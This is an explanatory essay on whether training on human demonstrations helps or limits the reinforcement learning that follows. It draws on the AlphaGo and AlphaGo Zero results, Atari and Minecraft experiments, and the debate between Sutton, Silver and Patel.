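# Whether human demonstrations help or limit the reinforcement learning that follows them

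## Learning from human examples and learning by trial and error

Engineers have two main ways to train a machine to do a task well. In imitation learning, they collect records of what people did, such as game replays or written solutions. They then train the machine to predict the action each person took in these demonstrations. In reinforcement learning (RL), the machine acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. Many systems have learned by imitation first and then by RL, including language models and programs that play Go, StarCraft II and Minecraft.

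Researchers disagree about how learning from human examples affects the reinforcement learning that follows. Some argue that without the examples, the learner would never succeed by trial and error. Others argue that the examples limit the learner to human habits, and that it would end up stronger if it started from scratch.

### The basic terms, in a game of tic-tac-toe

A policy is a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation. On an empty tic-tac-toe board, it might give 60% to the center, a total of 30% to the corners and 10% to the edges. In modern systems, a neural network computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights. The reward could be 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. It comes only at the end of the game, so it doesn't show which moves led to the result.

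Suppose someone has written down a thousand games between decent players. Imitation learning adjusts the policy's weights to minimize the sum of −log π(a|o) over the recorded positions, where π(a|o) is the probability that the policy gives to the recorded move a in position o. The sum shrinks as the policy puts more probability on the moves people made. It doesn't depend on who won, and a blunder counts as much as a brilliant move. Imitation is also weak in long tasks, because one slip can take the policy into a position that nobody in the records reached, where it has no example to follow and is likely to slip again. *The Blindfolded Controller* (Khan, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) cites a theoretical bound on the performance lost to such slips. The bound grows with the square of the task's length.

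Reinforcement learning does not need records of human games. The policy plays, and the training procedure makes the moves from games it won more probable and the moves from games it lost less probable. In self-play, the policy plays against copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. Learning from scratch means starting with random weights and no demonstrations.

Trial and error depends on exploration, which means trying actions whose results the learner does not yet know. A tic-tac-toe policy that always opens in the corner never learns the value of opening in the center. Exploration is easy in tic-tac-toe, where even random play wins fairly often, but much harder when reward comes only after a long and exact sequence of actions. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) illustrates this with a walk along a cliff. At each step the walker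 has two possible actions, one of which sends it over the edge and back to the start, and the only reward lies at the far end. For a cliff of N steps, a random walker needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward once, which is about a thousand for N = 10 and about a billion for N = 30.

Most work on games compares players on the Elo scale, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player is rated d points above another, the higher-rated player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) points per game, with a draw counting as half a point. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four, a rule of thumb that Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues also give in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A lead of 400 means scoring ten points for every one the opponent scores. Only rating differences between players in the same pool are meaningful, so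 a rating of 1,500 in one experiment can't be compared with a rating of 1,500 in another.

### Where demonstrations enter

"Using human data" can mean at least five different things in RL, and a system may combine several of them.

- The demonstrations can supply the starting weights. Engineers train a policy by imitation and then let RL continue from there. This is a warm start. The tic-tac-toe learner begins its practice already playing like the people in the thousand recorded games.
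- They can serve as stored examples. Some RL methods keep a memory of past actions and results and train repeatedly on samples from it. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, loaded human play of Atari games into this memory. When the memory filled up, new experience overwrote the learner's own older experience but never the human play.
- They can set an anchor penalty, a cost that RL charges when the policy's action probabilities depart from those of the imitation-trained policy. The learner then maximizes reward minus β times the departure. A large β holds it close to human play even where the reward favors something else, and β = 0 sets it free.
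- They can provide strategies to follow. The learner earns extra reward for carrying out a plan taken from a human game, such as opening in a corner and then taking the opposite one.
- They can provide positions from which practice begins. Salimans and Chen placed their learner just before the end of a recorded success. Once at least 20% of its attempts matched the demonstrator's score from there, they moved the starting point back a little, and so on to the beginning of the game.

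The last method involves no copying, since the learner trains on reward alone, but it still removes most of the exploration. On the cliff, the learner has to master only one new step at a time, so the total effort grows with the square of N. When N is 30, the learner needs roughly a thousand steps, while blind search needs a billion.

In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, a StarCraft II program that used human data to set its starting weights, to reward certain strategies and to define an anchor penalty. Combining these methods makes it harder to tell which ones helped or hurt. An anchor penalty restrains the learner for as long as it applies, whereas starting weights don't pull the learner back once RL has changed them. A finding that "human data" held a system back could therefore be about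 the penalty and not apply to starting weights.

### Three kinds of help

Demonstrations can speed up learning, so that the learner reaches in an hour a level of performance it would otherwise have reached in a day. They can lead it to a reward it would never have found without them. They can also raise its final performance, the level at which further training brings no more improvement. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, a survey of how experience in one task helps with another, Taylor and Stone (2009) similarly distinguish initial performance, time to reach a set threshold and final performance. They add that a method can do better on some of these measures and worse on others.

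In the Atari experiments of Hester and colleagues, demonstrations mostly made learning faster. The learner that had them was ahead in 41 of 42 games over the first million steps, and the learner without them took 83 million steps on average to catch up. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of keys, ladders and traps, is different because random actions rarely earn a reward. Salimans and Chen report that they do so only about once in half a million steps, and that later rewards require much longer sequences of actions.

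A higher final level is the hardest of these to demonstrate. *Player-1* (2026) comes close with a pretrained model playing Minecraft. RL applied directly to that model leveled off at 16.67% success on a panel of 100 tasks. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is imitation learning applied to a model that already has general training, reached 17.67% alone, and SFT followed by RL reached 51.67%. However, these results come from one fixed RL budget, and a model that seems to have leveled off may still improve if more training leads to a chance discovery.

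Khan and colleagues' trial on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft, leaves the same doubt. Their demonstrations came not from people but from a pretrained model that chose actions from a written description of the task. A learner that began by imitating a single landing reached an average score of 200 after 216,000 steps, while one that started from scratch had not reached it after a million. The trial doesn't show whether the second learner would have reached that score with more training, such as ten million steps. The demonstration may therefore have only sped up learning or, more valuably, made it possible to reach a score that the learner would not have reached without it.

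### Three meanings of "cap"

The claim that human data caps performance also has several meanings, and people often cite evidence for one as if it supported another.

The mildest claim, the imitation cap, is about copying alone and holds that a pure imitator should not be expected to beat the people it imitates. This follows more or less from the training objective, which measures resemblance to the demonstrations rather than success at the task. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes for granted that imitators inherit the flaws in their demonstrations. When Silver and colleagues write that expert data "may impose a ceiling", they are also describing systems that learn to replicate experts' decisions. Even this cap has exceptions. If ten tic-tac-toe players each have a different bad habit, a policy that always plays the group's most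 common move has none of those habits.

A learner that starts from human demonstrations can surpass human level with practice. AlphaGo Master, whose training began with human games, beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. Beating the demonstrations themselves is a lesser achievement. Hester and colleagues' learner beat its best demonstration in 14 of 42 Atari games. Salimans and Chen's learner scored 74,500 in Montezuma's Revenge, against 71,500 for its demonstration. But Salimans and Chen had recorded that demonstration themselves, as novices with a tool for undoing mistakes, and expert players score more than ten times as much.

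The claim that matters most for deciding how to train a system is that a learner trained first on human demonstrations ends up performing worse than an otherwise identical learner that started from scratch. Superhuman play by the first learner does not refute this, because the one that started from scratch might have become even better.

The curves in the sketch below are invented. The vertical axis shows strength, and the horizontal axis shows training time. The letter w marks a warm-started learner, s marks a learner that starts from scratch, and an asterisk marks where the two overlap. The dots show an imitator that never goes on to RL.

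```
             Case A                 Case B                 Case C

                           ssssss
                 wwwwwwwwwswwwwww       wwwwwwwww*******       wwwwwwwwwwwwwwww
human level  --ww--------s-------   --ww--------s-------   --ww----------------
             ww.........s........   ww.........s........   ww..................
                     sss                    sss
             ssssssss               ssssssss               ssssssssssssssssssss
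                    ^                      ^                      ^
```

In all three cases, the imitation cap holds and the human-level cap fails. The relative cap holds only in Case A. In Case B the demonstrations only sped up learning, and in Case C the learner from scratch never began to improve. The warm start is far ahead at the caret in every case, so anyone who stopped training there would see no difference between them. The human-level cap can also hold where the relative cap fails, since the w curve might flatten out below human level with the s curve lower still.

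Tic-tac-toe is an example of Case B. No player can do better than perfect play, and a learner that keeps trying every move in every position will find it from any starting point. The dispute is about tasks that are far too large for a learner to try everything.

### The comparison that would test the relative cap

The right experiment would compare two learners with the same network, inputs, RL algorithm, reward, opponents and settings. One would start with weights from imitation learning and the other with random weights, and demonstrations would be used in no other way. Both would train until their performance levelled off, then play each other and outside opponents. Researchers would repeat the experiment several times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance events in a run.

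Taylor and Stone warn that it may be difficult to tell when a learner has converged, and that convergence may take prohibitively long. Repeating runs with different seeds also matters. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), which trained learners for a tabletop game with magnetic pegs, tested warm and random starts with both sparse and detailed rewards. A preliminary run with one seed suggested that the warm start did harm when the reward was detailed, but the effect disappeared with more seeds and a different test opponent. With sparse reward, two of the five randomly started runs collapsed into scoring against themselves, and none of the warm-started runs did, so comparing just one run of each kind could have shown a large benefit from the warm start or almost none.

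Some small studies compare starting points under properly matched conditions. Khan and colleagues changed only the policy's starting weights, and the warm start did better on all seven of their tasks. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) kept the RL settings fixed and changed only the starting model for language-model agents in a simulated shop, a simulated household and a search task. Models with no supervised stage did worst everywhere. Models that had imitated demonstrations did better, but they rarely caught up with models that had also learned from the results of their own actions before any reward was available. However, RL ran for the same number of steps in every case, so the results may not show the final level each model would reach with more training.

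The best-known comparisons are between whole systems, so the effect of starting from human demonstrations has to be inferred. AlphaGo Zero learned Go from scratch and defeated AlphaGo Master, but it also did without Master's handcrafted input features and its method of playing positions out to the end. The AlphaStar team compared training with and without human data in short runs on one map with one match-up. Hester and colleagues list six differences between their learner and the one without demonstrations.

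### Research judgment

The same question now arises for research judgment, the ability to tell in advance which research questions, ideas or experiments will lead to good results. Experts' past choices are on record in the papers they wrote and the projects they pursued, so a model has plenty to imitate. But research outcomes are slow and expensive to obtain, so the model gets few trials, and it matters a lot whether starting from human examples helps it learn more from those trials or only makes it keep the experts' preferences.

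## The view that human examples hold a learner back, and the evidence from Go

Richard Sutton and David Silver have made the best-known case that human examples hold a learner back. Sutton invented many of the basic methods of reinforcement learning and received the 2024 Turing Award. Silver, his former student, led the AlphaGo project at Google's DeepMind. Both treat Go as their clearest evidence. But they use "human knowledge" to mean much more than recorded demonstrations, and the Go programs they compare also differ in ways other than their use of human games.

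### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that the same pattern has recurred over 70 years of AI research. Researchers build what they know about a task into their programs, which always helps in the short term and satisfies them. In the long run, this approach "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", and a general method that improves as computers get faster overtakes it. Sutton names two such methods, search (working through possible continuations) and learning.

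His first example is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game. In Go, he writes, researchers spent years using human knowledge to avoid search, and those efforts proved "irrelevant, or worse" once others applied search at scale. He finds the same pattern in computer vision and in speech recognition, where statistical methods beat programs that relied on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

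Sutton claims that human knowledge gets in the way, not just that it becomes unnecessary as computers improve. He gives three reasons. Researchers who spend time building human knowledge into programs have less time to work on methods that rely on computation. They also become psychologically committed to the approach they have invested in. Finally, human knowledge tends to complicate a method so that it makes poorer use of extra computation. The first two reasons are about researchers and the third is about program design. None of them implies that a network trained on human moves is harder to improve than one with random weights.

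Most of the essay's examples also concern knowledge that programmers wrote in by hand, such as rules and features, rather than data like recorded games. In speech recognition, the methods that beat hand-written theories learned from very large sets of recorded human speech. Language models, which also learn from human data, are a similarly awkward case for the essay. In a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton called them both a positive and a negative example of his lesson. He said they made it possible to use enormous computation but are eventually limited by the finite supply of human text.

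In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel accepted that future systems may well learn mostly from experience, but asked why they couldn't start with a language model and learn from there. Sutton replied that in every case of the bitter lesson, researchers could have started with human knowledge and then used the scalable method, and "there's never any reason why that has to be bad." In practice, though, he said "it has always turned out to be bad". He speculated that this was because people "get locked into the human knowledge approach".

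This concession weakens the case for the relative cap, the claim that starting from demonstrations leaves a learner weaker in the end. If the problem is that research teams grow attached to human knowledge, a team can avoid it by using demonstrations for a week and then relying on RL. The word "always" is also too strong if it covers recorded demonstrations. In the Minecraft experiments of *Player-1*, the model that imitated before RL did about three times as well as the one that went straight to RL, although the comparison used a single fixed training budget.

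Sutton also made a more philosophical argument to Patel, that prior knowledge has to be an early belief about some truth. A system that only imitates has no definition of a right action, he said, so its habits can't count as beliefs about which actions are right. This is a serious objection to imitation alone, but it no longer applies once RL begins, because the reward then defines what is right. Sutton himself said that in reinforcement learning, people can supply knowledge about good actions and the learner can check it. Patel thought imitation lets a model get some answers right, which gives RL something to reward.

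Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one 70-year period and need not hold for the next.

### Several ceilings under one name

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) extend the argument to today's systems. They argue that AI is leaving an "era of human data" and that agents will soon learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They write that the human-centered approach has imposed a ceiling: "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". They give several reasons, which describe different ways a learner would be limited.

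One argument is that the best human data in mathematics, coding and science is running out, and that existing data doesn't contain undiscovered theorems and technologies. This is a good reason to expect little further progress from imitation alone, but it isn't an argument against using the existing data as a starting point.

Another argument concerns the reward. Developers often train language models on the judgments of human raters, who score an answer before anyone has seen its consequences. Suppose a science agent proposes an unusual experiment that would work, but the expert rating it thinks it's a waste of time. The low score trains the agent to make such proposals less often. Silver and Sutton call the result an "impenetrable ceiling" and recommend grounded rewards, which come from what actually happens, such as the measured strength of a new material. The mechanism is convincing,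 but it depends on the source of the reward, not on the starting weights. Human raters would impose the same ceiling on a learner that started from scratch, while rewards from experiments would remove it even for a learner that started from demonstrations.

Silver and Sutton's argument about inherited ways of thinking comes closest to the relative cap. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, one trained on reasoning from 1,000 years ago in terms of God, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People got past each stage by making hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles. An agent that can't do this will become an "echo chamber" of what people already believe.

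The history can also support the opposite conclusion. The physicists who replaced Newton's mechanics had learned it as students, and that didn't prevent them from seeing where it failed. They needed evidence and a willingness to act on it. Silver and Sutton's own remedy is similar. They want the agent to "test its inherited assumptions against reality", so they assume that it has some and can give them up.

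AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, also started with human work. It is a DeepMind program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, and it was the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Silver and Sutton, it first learned from about 100,000 formal proofs written by human mathematicians, and its RL algorithm then generated a hundred million more. Silver (2025), in *The Era of Experience*, the abstract of a talk in Cambridge, again lists AlphaProof among the illustrations of an "inevitable transition" away from human data. If AlphaProof illustrates the thesis, then the thesis is that experience should supply most of what a system learns from, which is compatible with a modest human start. Silver and Sutton also name a benefit of human data, which is that strong priors from it "reduced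 the reliance on exploration".

### Two companies founded on the argument

Both men have now started companies, and the companies take different positions on human examples.

Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, Kahn reported in January (2026, *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI*). In April the London company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed round ever in Europe (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital, describes the method as RL from a clean base, with "no pre-training, no human data to shortcut the system". This is the strong form of the view, which rules out even a brief start from human data. Three of the six cofounders Silver had hired by September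 had worked with him on AlphaStar, which relied on human games in several ways.

Sutton founded the company Oak Lab with Khurram Javed, his former doctoral student, to build agents that never stop learning. Javed told Sequoia Capital that developers can do as much pre-training as they like. He objects instead to freezing the weights afterward, because the model then learns nothing lasting from use. If today's models simply kept learning from one example at a time, each new lesson would damage old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Oak proposes two changes to prevent this. Every weight gets its own learning speed, which the system also learns, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. The training procedure also keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the random variety that a network starts with.

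Javed does expect to train new models from scratch, but his reason is technical. The algorithms have to learn how to learn from the beginning, so nobody can add them to a finished model. Human culture would be part of what such an agent experiences. When the interviewer asked about AlphaGo's successors, Sutton said their success had made him feel vindicated. He added that it "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help.

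The money shows how confident investors are in Silver, but it adds no evidence about human examples. Both men cite Go as their evidence.

### How AlphaGo used human games

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines. They try to surround territory and can capture each other's stones by enclosing them. Go has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all, so a strong program has to judge which moves to consider and who is ahead.

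The first AlphaGo used two neural networks for these judgments. According to Silver and colleagues, the team trained a policy network by imitation to predict the moves of human experts, then refined it with RL. The team then had this network play against itself and trained a value network to predict the winner of those games from the board position. During a match, a search program looked ahead, using the policy network to select promising moves and the value network to evaluate the resulting positions. It also evaluated positions with rollouts, which are fast, rough games played out to the end.

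This version, AlphaGo Fan, beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo Lee had larger networks, and its value network learned from games that the full program, including its search, had played against itself. The team repeated that procedure several times. AlphaGo was therefore already moving toward learning from its own play before the team removed human games from its training.

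### How AlphaGo Zero learned without them

AlphaGo Zero uses a single network that takes in a board position and outputs a probability p for each move and a value v, between −1 and 1, that estimates who will win. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

1. The program considers a position by running 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches one that the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the result into the record of every move along the line.
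2. The program chooses its move according to how many simulations tried each one. For the first 30 moves of a game it picks at random in proportion to these counts, so that the games vary. After that it always takes the move with the highest count.
3. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its value comes closer to the actual result.
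5. After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

Within a simulation, the search always follows the move a with the highest score, which Silver and colleagues define as

Q(a) + k · P(a) · √(total visits) / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that move a has led to so far, P(a) is the probability the network gave it, and N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it. The constant k sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has rarely tried. The bonus shrinks each time the search tries the move, so the search eventually favors moves that have led to good positions over moves that only looked promising at first.

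The training step minimizes the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game for the player to move, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term penalizes wrong predictions of the winner. In the second, π(a) is the share of the simulations that went to move a, so the term penalizes the network for giving low probability to moves the search tried often. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, discourages large weights θ.

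The middle term is an imitation loss. If π(a) were 1 for the move a human expert played and 0 for all others, it would reduce to −log p for that move, the same quantity that a network minimizes when it copies people. Silver and colleagues trained their human-imitating network with the same formula, but with a much lower weight on predicting the winner. AlphaGo Zero also learns by copying, but it copies its own search, which becomes stronger whenever the network does, while a fixed collection of human games does not improve.

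Search raised the finished network's Elo rating from 3,055, which it reached by simply playing its most probable move, to 5,185.

This kind of loop could still get stuck if the network gives a good move almost no probability, because the search may never try the move, and then nothing in the training data will raise its probability. To prevent this, the program adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root, the position in which it has to move. It replaces each move's probability p(a) with 0.75 p(a) + 0.25 η(a), where the η values are random, add up to 1 and are concentrated on a few moves.

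Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.1%. After 1,600 simulations that all tried other moves, its bonus is k × 0.001 × 40, or 0.04k, which is too small to matter if other moves look good. If the noise gives that move a share of 20%, its probability at the root rises to about 5% and its bonus to about 2k, so the search is much more likely to try it. If the move turns out well, its average value rises, more simulations follow, and the next round of training raises the probability the network gives it. If it turns out badly, the search drops it.

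A network trained on human games gives very low probabilities to moves that people don't play. This is the most plausible way for a human start to limit later learning, but the noise and the search give the learner a way to correct it. Correcting it is easy in Go because the program has the exact rules and can play out any sequence of moves immediately. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that programs can plan in games because people already know exactly how the moves work. In his view, the field still lacks systems that learn for themselves a model of how actions work and then plan with it.

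### The results

The first run of AlphaGo Zero lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games. Its network had 20 residual blocks, groups of layers with a shortcut connection that makes deep networks easier to train. After 36 hours the program overtook AlphaGo Lee, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the conditions of the match against Lee Sedol, with two hours of thinking time for each player. It used four of Google's AI chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee.

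Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same architecture purely by imitation, on games from an online Go server. It predicted 60.4% of the human moves in test games, a record at the time. It was much stronger than the self-taught program at first, because self-play begins with random moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

The self-taught network's top choice matched the professionals' move in 49.0% of positions, against 54.3% for the network trained to imitate them. But it predicted the winners of their games more accurately, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. Because AlphaGo Zero was stronger but worse at predicting human moves, Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a strategy "qualitatively different to human play".

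The difference was limited, though. A network that had never seen a human game chose the same move as professionals about half the time, in a game with hundreds of legal moves. The larger and stronger network from the later run did so slightly more often, in 51.3% of positions. During training AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered much of what people know. After three hours it played greedily for captures, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of judging which groups of stones can survive. It found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals use and later favored variations that were previously unknown. It was surprisingly late to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn in their first lessons.

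For the second run, the team doubled the network to 40 blocks and trained it for 40 days on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had first been trained on human games, by 89 games to 11. The table compares the four programs, all of which used rollouts except AlphaGo Zero.

| Program | Starting weights | Inputs | Network | Chips used in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | Handcrafted features | Separate policy and value networks | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
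| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | Handcrafted features | Separate networks, 12 layers each | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | Handcrafted features | One residual network, size not given | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random | Stones only | One residual network, 40 blocks | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

GPUs are graphics processors, which are also good at running neural networks, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for that purpose.

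### Whether the human games were what held the earlier programs back

In DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the program's power to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Many people have since read the result this way. When Patel mentioned AlphaZero, the successor that also learned chess and shogi, Sutton said it had improved on AlphaGo because "it did not use human knowledge but just went from experience."

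The comparison with the imitation-trained network can't support that reading. Silver and colleagues conclude that pure RL reaches "much better asymptotic performance" than training on human expert data, which is true for their experiment. But the imitation network received no RL afterwards, so it stayed at the level of its fixed training set while the other network trained through self-play for three days. The experiment is good evidence for the imitation cap, the limit on copying alone. To test the relative cap, the team would have had to train the imitation network further in the same self-play loop and measure its final performance.

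In this setting, less than a day of self-play made up for everything the network had gained from human games. A day of self-play was roughly 1.6 million games at the run's average rate. Silver and colleagues say that learning without human data takes "just a few more hours". The extra games were a small burden for DeepMind, because its computers could play 1.6 million in a day. The same number of trials would be infeasible in a task where each one takes a week.

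AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, which looks like the most decisive result, could be due to its new network architecture rather than to learning without human examples. To isolate the effect of architecture, Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Changing to residual blocks added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 1,200 points corresponds to an expected score of 99.9%, so if these gains carried over to the match, the new architecture alone would have been enough for a result close to 100–0.

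The same changes might have been worth less within AlphaGo Lee, because the four networks had learned from AlphaGo Zero's games and played with its search. Elo differences between closely related programs also tend to be too large. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high". Still, architecture explains so much of the gap that the match gives almost no information about the effect of the human games. The training algorithm had changed as well. In the same announcement where they discuss the limits of human knowledge, Silver and Hassabis list the simpler inputs, the single network and the absence of rollouts as improvements, but credit most of the gain in power to the new algorithm.

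AlphaGo Master is a much better comparison. It used the same type of network, RL algorithm and search as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with imitation of human games. The 89–11 result would be strong evidence for the relative cap if that were the only difference, but Master also kept AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted features and rollouts. The AlphaGo Zero that beat it had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days, while Silver and colleagues don't give Master's number of blocks or training time. They also report no match between Master and the smaller AlphaGo Zero that trained for three days, which would have shown how much size and time contributed.

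So the 327-point gap between the two programs could come from the human start, the features, the rollouts, a larger network, longer training or some mixture of these. Some of these differences may have partly offset each other. If the handcrafted features helped Master, for example, the other differences must have set it back by more than 327 points. Each program also comes from a single training run, so nobody knows how much the result would vary if the team repeated it.

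Programs that started from human games could still make very large gains. AlphaGo Master was rated 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee, and both began from human games and used the same handcrafted features and rollouts. The gain came with the new network and the new way of learning from self-play. The further gain from Master to Zero, the only one that could reflect the removal of human games, was less than a third as large. A developer who had kept the human games and adopted everything else would have had one of the two strongest Go programs in existence.

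AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master learned from people first, but both surpassed human level and went beyond known ideas. Silver and Hassabis write that AlphaGo Zero's creative moves "echoed and surpassed" the novel techniques that AlphaGo had already played against Lee Sedol and against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player.

AlphaGo Zero proves that human examples are unnecessary for superhuman Go. The strongest program was the one trained without them, which is some evidence that they did mild harm. That evidence is weak because Silver and colleagues report no matched run in which the 40-block network started from imitation-trained weights.

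### Blind spots in self-taught programs

Later work on Go found a weakness in a program trained by self-play. KataGo, an open-source program developed by David Wu, learned in much the same way as AlphaGo Zero and plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could defeat the opponent.

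It won by steering the game into positions that rarely arise in self-play. In the most effective attack, KataGo's stones form a large ring around some of the opponent's. The opponent then slowly encircles the ring, and KataGo does not detect the danger until it can no longer save the stones. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer's help. It also worked against other superhuman Go programs.

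A learner that practices only against itself sees only the positions its own play produces. It can become superhuman in those positions while still playing badly in ones just outside them. Random noise at the root of the search doesn't help much when reaching those unfamiliar positions takes a long series of unusual moves. KataGo's developers responded by starting some training games from positions outside its own play, including positions from the attack. This made the original attack far less effective, but Tseng and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* that new attacks could still beat the retrained program.

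The blind spot doesn't show that KataGo should have begun by imitating people. Rings of this kind are rare in human games too, so a program that started from those games might have had the same weakness. KataGo's developers also used the added positions as starting points for practice and had KataGo learn what to play there through RL, without training it to copy anyone's moves.

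## The view that human examples bring success within reach, and the evidence from Atari and StarCraft II

In Go, one of the two players always wins, so AlphaGo Zero received useful rewards from its first games, when it was still playing at random. In many other tasks, a learner that acts at random almost never succeeds, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. The main argument for human examples is that they supply the first successes. Much of the evidence for this comes from Atari games with rare rewards and from StarCraft II, where a good plan can take thousands of steps to produce results.

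### Why a learner needs early successes

A common form of RL adjusts the policy's weights after each attempt. For every action a that the policy took in a situation o, it changes them in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇ log π(a|o)

R is the reward for the attempt, b is the average reward of recent attempts, and ∇ log π(a|o) is the direction to move the weights to make the action more probable. The update makes an attempt's actions more probable if its reward was above that average and less probable if it was below. If every attempt scores zero, R and b are both zero and the weights never change.

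Suppose a task takes 20 steps, offers ten actions at each step and gives a reward only if all 20 choices are right. A random policy succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts. If imitation has taught the policy to make the right choice 80% of the time, it completes all 20 steps in 0.8^20, or about 1.2%, of its attempts. That gives RL about twelve successes to reinforce in every thousand attempts. If RL then raises the accuracy at each step to 90%, the success rate increases to 12%, and at 99.5% accuracy it reaches 90%.

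The essay *Will scaling work* describes the same progression for language models. Once a model can write a correct 500-line program one time in 100, RL can reward that success, and the rate soon rises to 10 and then 90 in 100. The model can then move on to 1,000-line programs, which it will now sometimes get right.

The argument requires only that copying the demonstrators lifts the success rate from practically zero to a level RL can detect, so the demonstrators don't have to be experts. It also doesn't imply that the learner should stay close to the demonstrations once it starts succeeding.

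### Patel's reply to Sutton

Sutton rejected this argument when Patel put it to him in their interview. Patel (2025) returned to it a few days later in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*. He agreed with much of Sutton's criticism of language models, including their dependence on a limited supply of human data, but held that imitation and RL complement each other.

Patel took a comparison from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In 2024 Sutskever called text from the web the "fossil fuel" of model training, as Vedder recounts in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*. Patel argued that fossil fuels will run out, but that using them did not lead civilization into a dead end, and that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. In the same way, human data could be a cheap and plentiful resource that gets AI to the point where it no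 longer needs human data.

Comparing human data to fossil fuel supports the point that a finite resource can be useful, but it doesn't show that the effects of human data wear off once a learner moves on to experience. Economies built around coal and oil have been slow to change, much as Sutton complains that researchers get locked into human knowledge.

Patel then turned to Go, where AlphaGo became superhuman even though it began by learning from human games. He accepted that AlphaZero was better, but noted that it also used much more computation. He concluded that human data isn't necessarily harmful, and that "at enough scale, it isn't significantly helpful."

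Without a matched comparison of the two starting points, Go is compatible with his view and also with a mild version of Sutton's.

Patel and Sutton disagree less about the long run than about how to get there. Patel thinks AI will probably find a way of learning that needs no initial knowledge and outperforms every earlier method. He expects systems that began with human data to come first and then build successors along Sutton's lines.

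Patel also argued that imitation is a very short form of RL. A language model guesses the next token (a word or part of a word) and is rewarded according to how well it predicted what a person wrote. The mathematics partly supports him. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 for choosing the recorded action a* and 0 for anything else. Its expected reward is π(a*), so on average RL moves the weights by π(a*) · ∇ log π(a*). Imitation moves them in the same direction, by ∇ log π(a*).

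Both steps point in the same direction, but the RL step equals the imitation step multiplied by π(a*), the probability that the policy gives the recorded action. If that probability is 0.1%, the imitation step is 1,000 times larger. Imitation therefore learns fastest from the actions the policy makes least likely, which RL can barely learn because it hardly ever tries them. This makes the two methods less alike than Patel suggests, but it helps his case because it explains how demonstrations can teach what trial and error would miss.

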